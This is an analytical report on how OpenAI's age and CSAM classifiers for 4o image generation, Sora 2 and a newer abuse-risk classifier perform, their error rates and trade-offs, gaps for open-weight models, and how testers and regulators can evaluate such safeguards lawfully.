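For 4o image generation, released in March 2025, OpenAI built a new classifier from its Sora classifier to give each uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. OpenAI designed it to label a picture with both an adult and a child "photorealistic child", for the same reason that age estimators use the youngest face.

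At launch, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, but they could generate photorealistic images of children from a text prompt, subject to the other policies. The rules probably differed because an uploaded photograph may show a real child, whom an edit could harm directly.

OpenAI also tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child", and warned that the classifier might mistake younger-looking adults for children. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 photorealistic children and 919 photorealistic adults. The classifier found 97% of the children with a precision of 80%. These results were almost the same as Sora's, but it wrongly flagged different pictures.

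The published rates imply about 1,080 correct "child" labels and about 270 wrong ones. The classifier labelled only 77.6% of the adults as adults, leaving 206 who were not. It recognised 99% of all the photorealistic people as people, so it can have put at most about 30 of those 206 adults in the "no person" group and must have labelled the remaining 176 to 206 as children. It therefore wrongly flagged about one adult in five, compared with one in 38 for Sora's classifier.

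| | Sora | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children flagged | 97.9% | 97% |
| Realistic adults wrongly flagged | 2.6% | 19–22% |
| Precision on the whole test set | 81% | 80% |
| Precision if 1% of photographs of people show a child | 27% | 4–5% |

The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical service, where about 95 of every 100 photographs that the 4o classifier flagged would show only adults.

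The cautious tuning probably explains part of the increase in wrong flags. But more cautious tuning should also detect more children in the same pictures, and the detection rate didn't rise, so the second test set may have been harder, perhaps because it contained more young adults. Wrong flags may stop adults who look young from editing photographs of themselves. OpenAI can defend this caution for requests to undress or sexualise someone, but less easily for a request to remove a lamp post from the background. Applying a stricter limit only to sexual edits would have let these users make other edits.

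According to the 4o card, OpenAI also sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors. A classifier that judges only appearance could pass a 17-year-old public figure who looks 22, whereas a system that recognises the name in the prompt could use the person's actual age, which the provider can look up.

OpenAI's results for sexual content in the same card don't include a separate rate for minors. On 364 conversations about erotic content from outside testers, the system's prompt and output blocking let an unsafe result through 2.9% of the time and wrongly refused 8.8% of the time. On 927 conversations that OpenAI generated automatically, the rates were 1.0% and 12.5%. The wrong refusal rate was 0.4% on text prompts that OpenAI chose to represent ordinary use across all its policies. That is a better guide to how often most users met a wrong refusal, but the rate could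 still be high for parents, teachers or people who look young.

### Sora 2 and the age of the user

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted all video uploads at launch, as well as image uploads that showed a photorealistic person. An exception was the cameo feature, which let users consent to appear in videos themselves. If the classifiers detected a potential minor in an upload, including a cameo, Sora 2 applied tighter limits to every later video based on that upload.

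Attaching the result to the upload means the age check doesn't have to succeed again for each video. The tighter limits still apply even if a teenager's face is clear in the original but half-hidden in the generated video. But an adult whom the classifier mistakes for a minor would also face those limits in every video made from that upload.

Sora 2 also had stricter limits for users whom OpenAI believed to be under 18. An estimate of the user's age helps a provider decide what that user should see, but it can't establish how old a generated person looks, because users can request pictures of people of any age. A cameo is an exception because the user is the person depicted, so account information could correct an age estimate made from the face.

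OpenAI reports that the safeguards on Sora 2's output caught 96.0% of violating adult sexual content that didn't use anyone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 3.8% of harmless content. For sexual content that used a likeness, they caught 98.4% and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless content. The results also cover violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion, but have no row for minors. The outside testers did examine OpenAI's policies on youth safety.

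The test method may explain why. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacked the usual training to refuse, and measured how much of the resulting content the safeguards caught. Testing for sexual images of minors this way would require producing them. The card refers readers to the 2024 card for the first Sora for details of OpenAI's protections against CSAM, and gives no new accuracy figures for the under-18 classifier.

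eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, now describes Sora in the past tense. The figures are still useful as evidence of how a large company designed and tested an age check, but they shouldn't be taken as the error rates of a current service.

### A classifier for abuse instead of age

OpenAI's newer classifier, released on 16 November 2026, gives an image a risk score for CSAM without separately estimating age. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced it alongside guidance for developers and support for investigators. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped train, evaluate and design the classifier.

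OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider hash matching, which can recognise an uploaded copy of known CSAM by its digital fingerprint. A newly generated image normally matches none of the known ones, so a classifier has to judge its content.

The estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as much abuse comes from images that users had uploaded. It may not hold for a generator's own output, where abusive pictures may be rarer or look different. Three early partners also reported results, which Newsroom America lists:

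- fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, said that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- invideo AI, which makes a video generator, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The 72% applies only to the images the classifier was most confident about. An operator that also reviewed images with lower scores would find more abusive ones, but its precision would presumably fall. The lower figure from invideo AI doesn't contradict fal's, because a company may have reasons not to ban a user even when the flag was correct.

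SafetyKit's result is the most useful for generated images because estimators trained on photographs have trouble with drawn faces. It suggests that a classifier trained for this purpose can handle many drawings. But without its false-flag rate on harmless drawings, an anime service can't tell how many lawful pictures the classifier would block.

Kumari reports that the classifier also has a signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. This signal is more useful on uploads than on the output of an operator's own generator, which the operator already knows is AI-generated. On uploads, it may help investigators decide whether a photograph could show a real child who needs help. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for consistent ways of classifying suspected synthetic material and for reports that investigators can act on more easily.

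A single risk score is convenient for finding CSAM but can't always replace an age check. Because the score combines age with sexual content, an operator can't use it to set a margin above 18 or to find minors who are drinking or smoking. If a picture of a naked adult gets a high score, reviewers can't tell from the score alone whether the classifier misjudged the adult's age.

OpenAI (2026) includes a model card for the classifier, covering its training data, performance by demographic group and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the makers of other such classifiers have been reluctant to be the first to publish this information, despite calls for evidence. They argue that publication helps organisations use a child-safety system more effectively and improve it. They are right that an operator needs error rates to choose a threshold sensibly, though the operator should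 still measure those rates on its own images.

At the same time, OpenAI changed how it treats ChatGPT users who try to obtain abusive material. According to Kumari, these users see a warning that explains the harm and directs them to specialist support. ChatGPT then removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, account closure and a report to the authorities.

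These steps are harsher than the warnings on Pornhub, which didn't lock anyone out. If the system wrongly flagged a nurse's request for a teaching image, she would be refused the image and lose access for a day, and she could lose her account after repeated false flags.

### Models without the provider's checks

All these safeguards run on machines the provider controls. OpenAI also scans for CSAM when other companies use its models through its developer interface, but says customers who meet strict criteria can have the scanning removed.

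Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The prompt check and the output check are usually separate programs that run before and after the generator, and a person running the model privately can leave out both, however accurate they are. Nobody else then sees a flagged prompt, closes an account or makes a report.

A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards built into its parameters. A developer can remove pictures of children from the training data, but Creţu and colleagues found that models trained this way could still generate images of children. The developer also can't rely on fixing a weakness later, because people can keep using the copy they already have.

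Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of on their own computers. The host runs the generator, so it can add both the prompt check and the image check even if the developer supplied neither. It can also see patterns across an account and report attempts. fal's trial of OpenAI's classifier is an example of a host checking images itself. Hosts may therefore be the most practical place for a regulator to require age checks on open-weight models, although such a requirement wouldn't affect people who run the models privately.

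Cost is less of an obstacle for small hosts than it was. OpenAI offers its classifier free to organisations it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says applicants must be able to review flagged content and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST, which provides free safety software, offers a tool called Coop for both tasks. A small host still has to find people to review the content, which is distressing work.

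### Who can test, and what they can measure

The conditions for using OpenAI's classifier also limit who can test it independently. A platform with moderators can compare the classifier's flags with the moderators' decisions. A university group that only wants to measure the error rates may have no process for reviewing and reporting CSAM, in which case it wouldn't qualify.

A larger obstacle is that, according to OpenAI, the US bans red-teaming with real or simulated CSAM. The company says its own testing of Sora complied with legal restrictions. A company therefore isn't allowed to generate illegal images to test its filters just because it developed the system. A tester without express legal permission has to examine the parts of the system separately.

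Testers can measure the age check on ordinary pictures and the sexual-content check on adult material, as OpenAI did for Sora and Sora 2.

A tester can evaluate the prompt check without any images by submitting written requests and recording which ones the filter flags, as long as the text itself is lawful. The filter must be disconnected from the generator during the test, because otherwise any request it misses could lead the tester to create an illegal image.

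Results from separate parts can say a surprising amount about the whole. Suppose an age check finds a share a of minors, a sexual-content check finds a share b of sexual pictures, and the system blocks a picture only when both succeed. For sexual pictures of minors, the share blocked must then lie between

a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b

If a is 98% and b is 96%, close to the published rates for Sora and Sora 2, the system would block between 94% and 96%. This range holds whether or not the two checks make mistakes independently. Weaker checks give a much wider range. For example, rates of 64% and 80% give a range of 44% to 64%.

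The calculation depends on a and b staying the same for the forbidden pictures, which a lawful test of the parts can't establish. For example, a sexual-content check tested on adults might respond differently to a child's body. A narrow range therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the test pictures are too easy.

Operators whose moderators review real flags, as in fal's trial, can measure precision. To estimate the TPR, an operator would also have to review a sample of the images its classifier passed, and that sample may have to be very large because abusive images may be so rare. If one passed image in 100,000 were abusive, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Reviewing only the images that scored just below the threshold is quicker, but it misses any abusive image that the classifier scored much lower.

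This gap in the evidence will matter more if regulators require particular tools. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom will require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown CSAM. The duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom also plans to consult on whether to direct some services to use specific technologies it considers effective.

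Ofcom is better placed than most researchers to find out which tools work, because the CPS lists Ofcom's online safety work among the defences to making an indecent image. Before requiring a tool, Ofcom should ask for separate error rates for older teenagers, young-looking adults and drawings, since services would have to install a required tool even if it missed most 17-year-olds.
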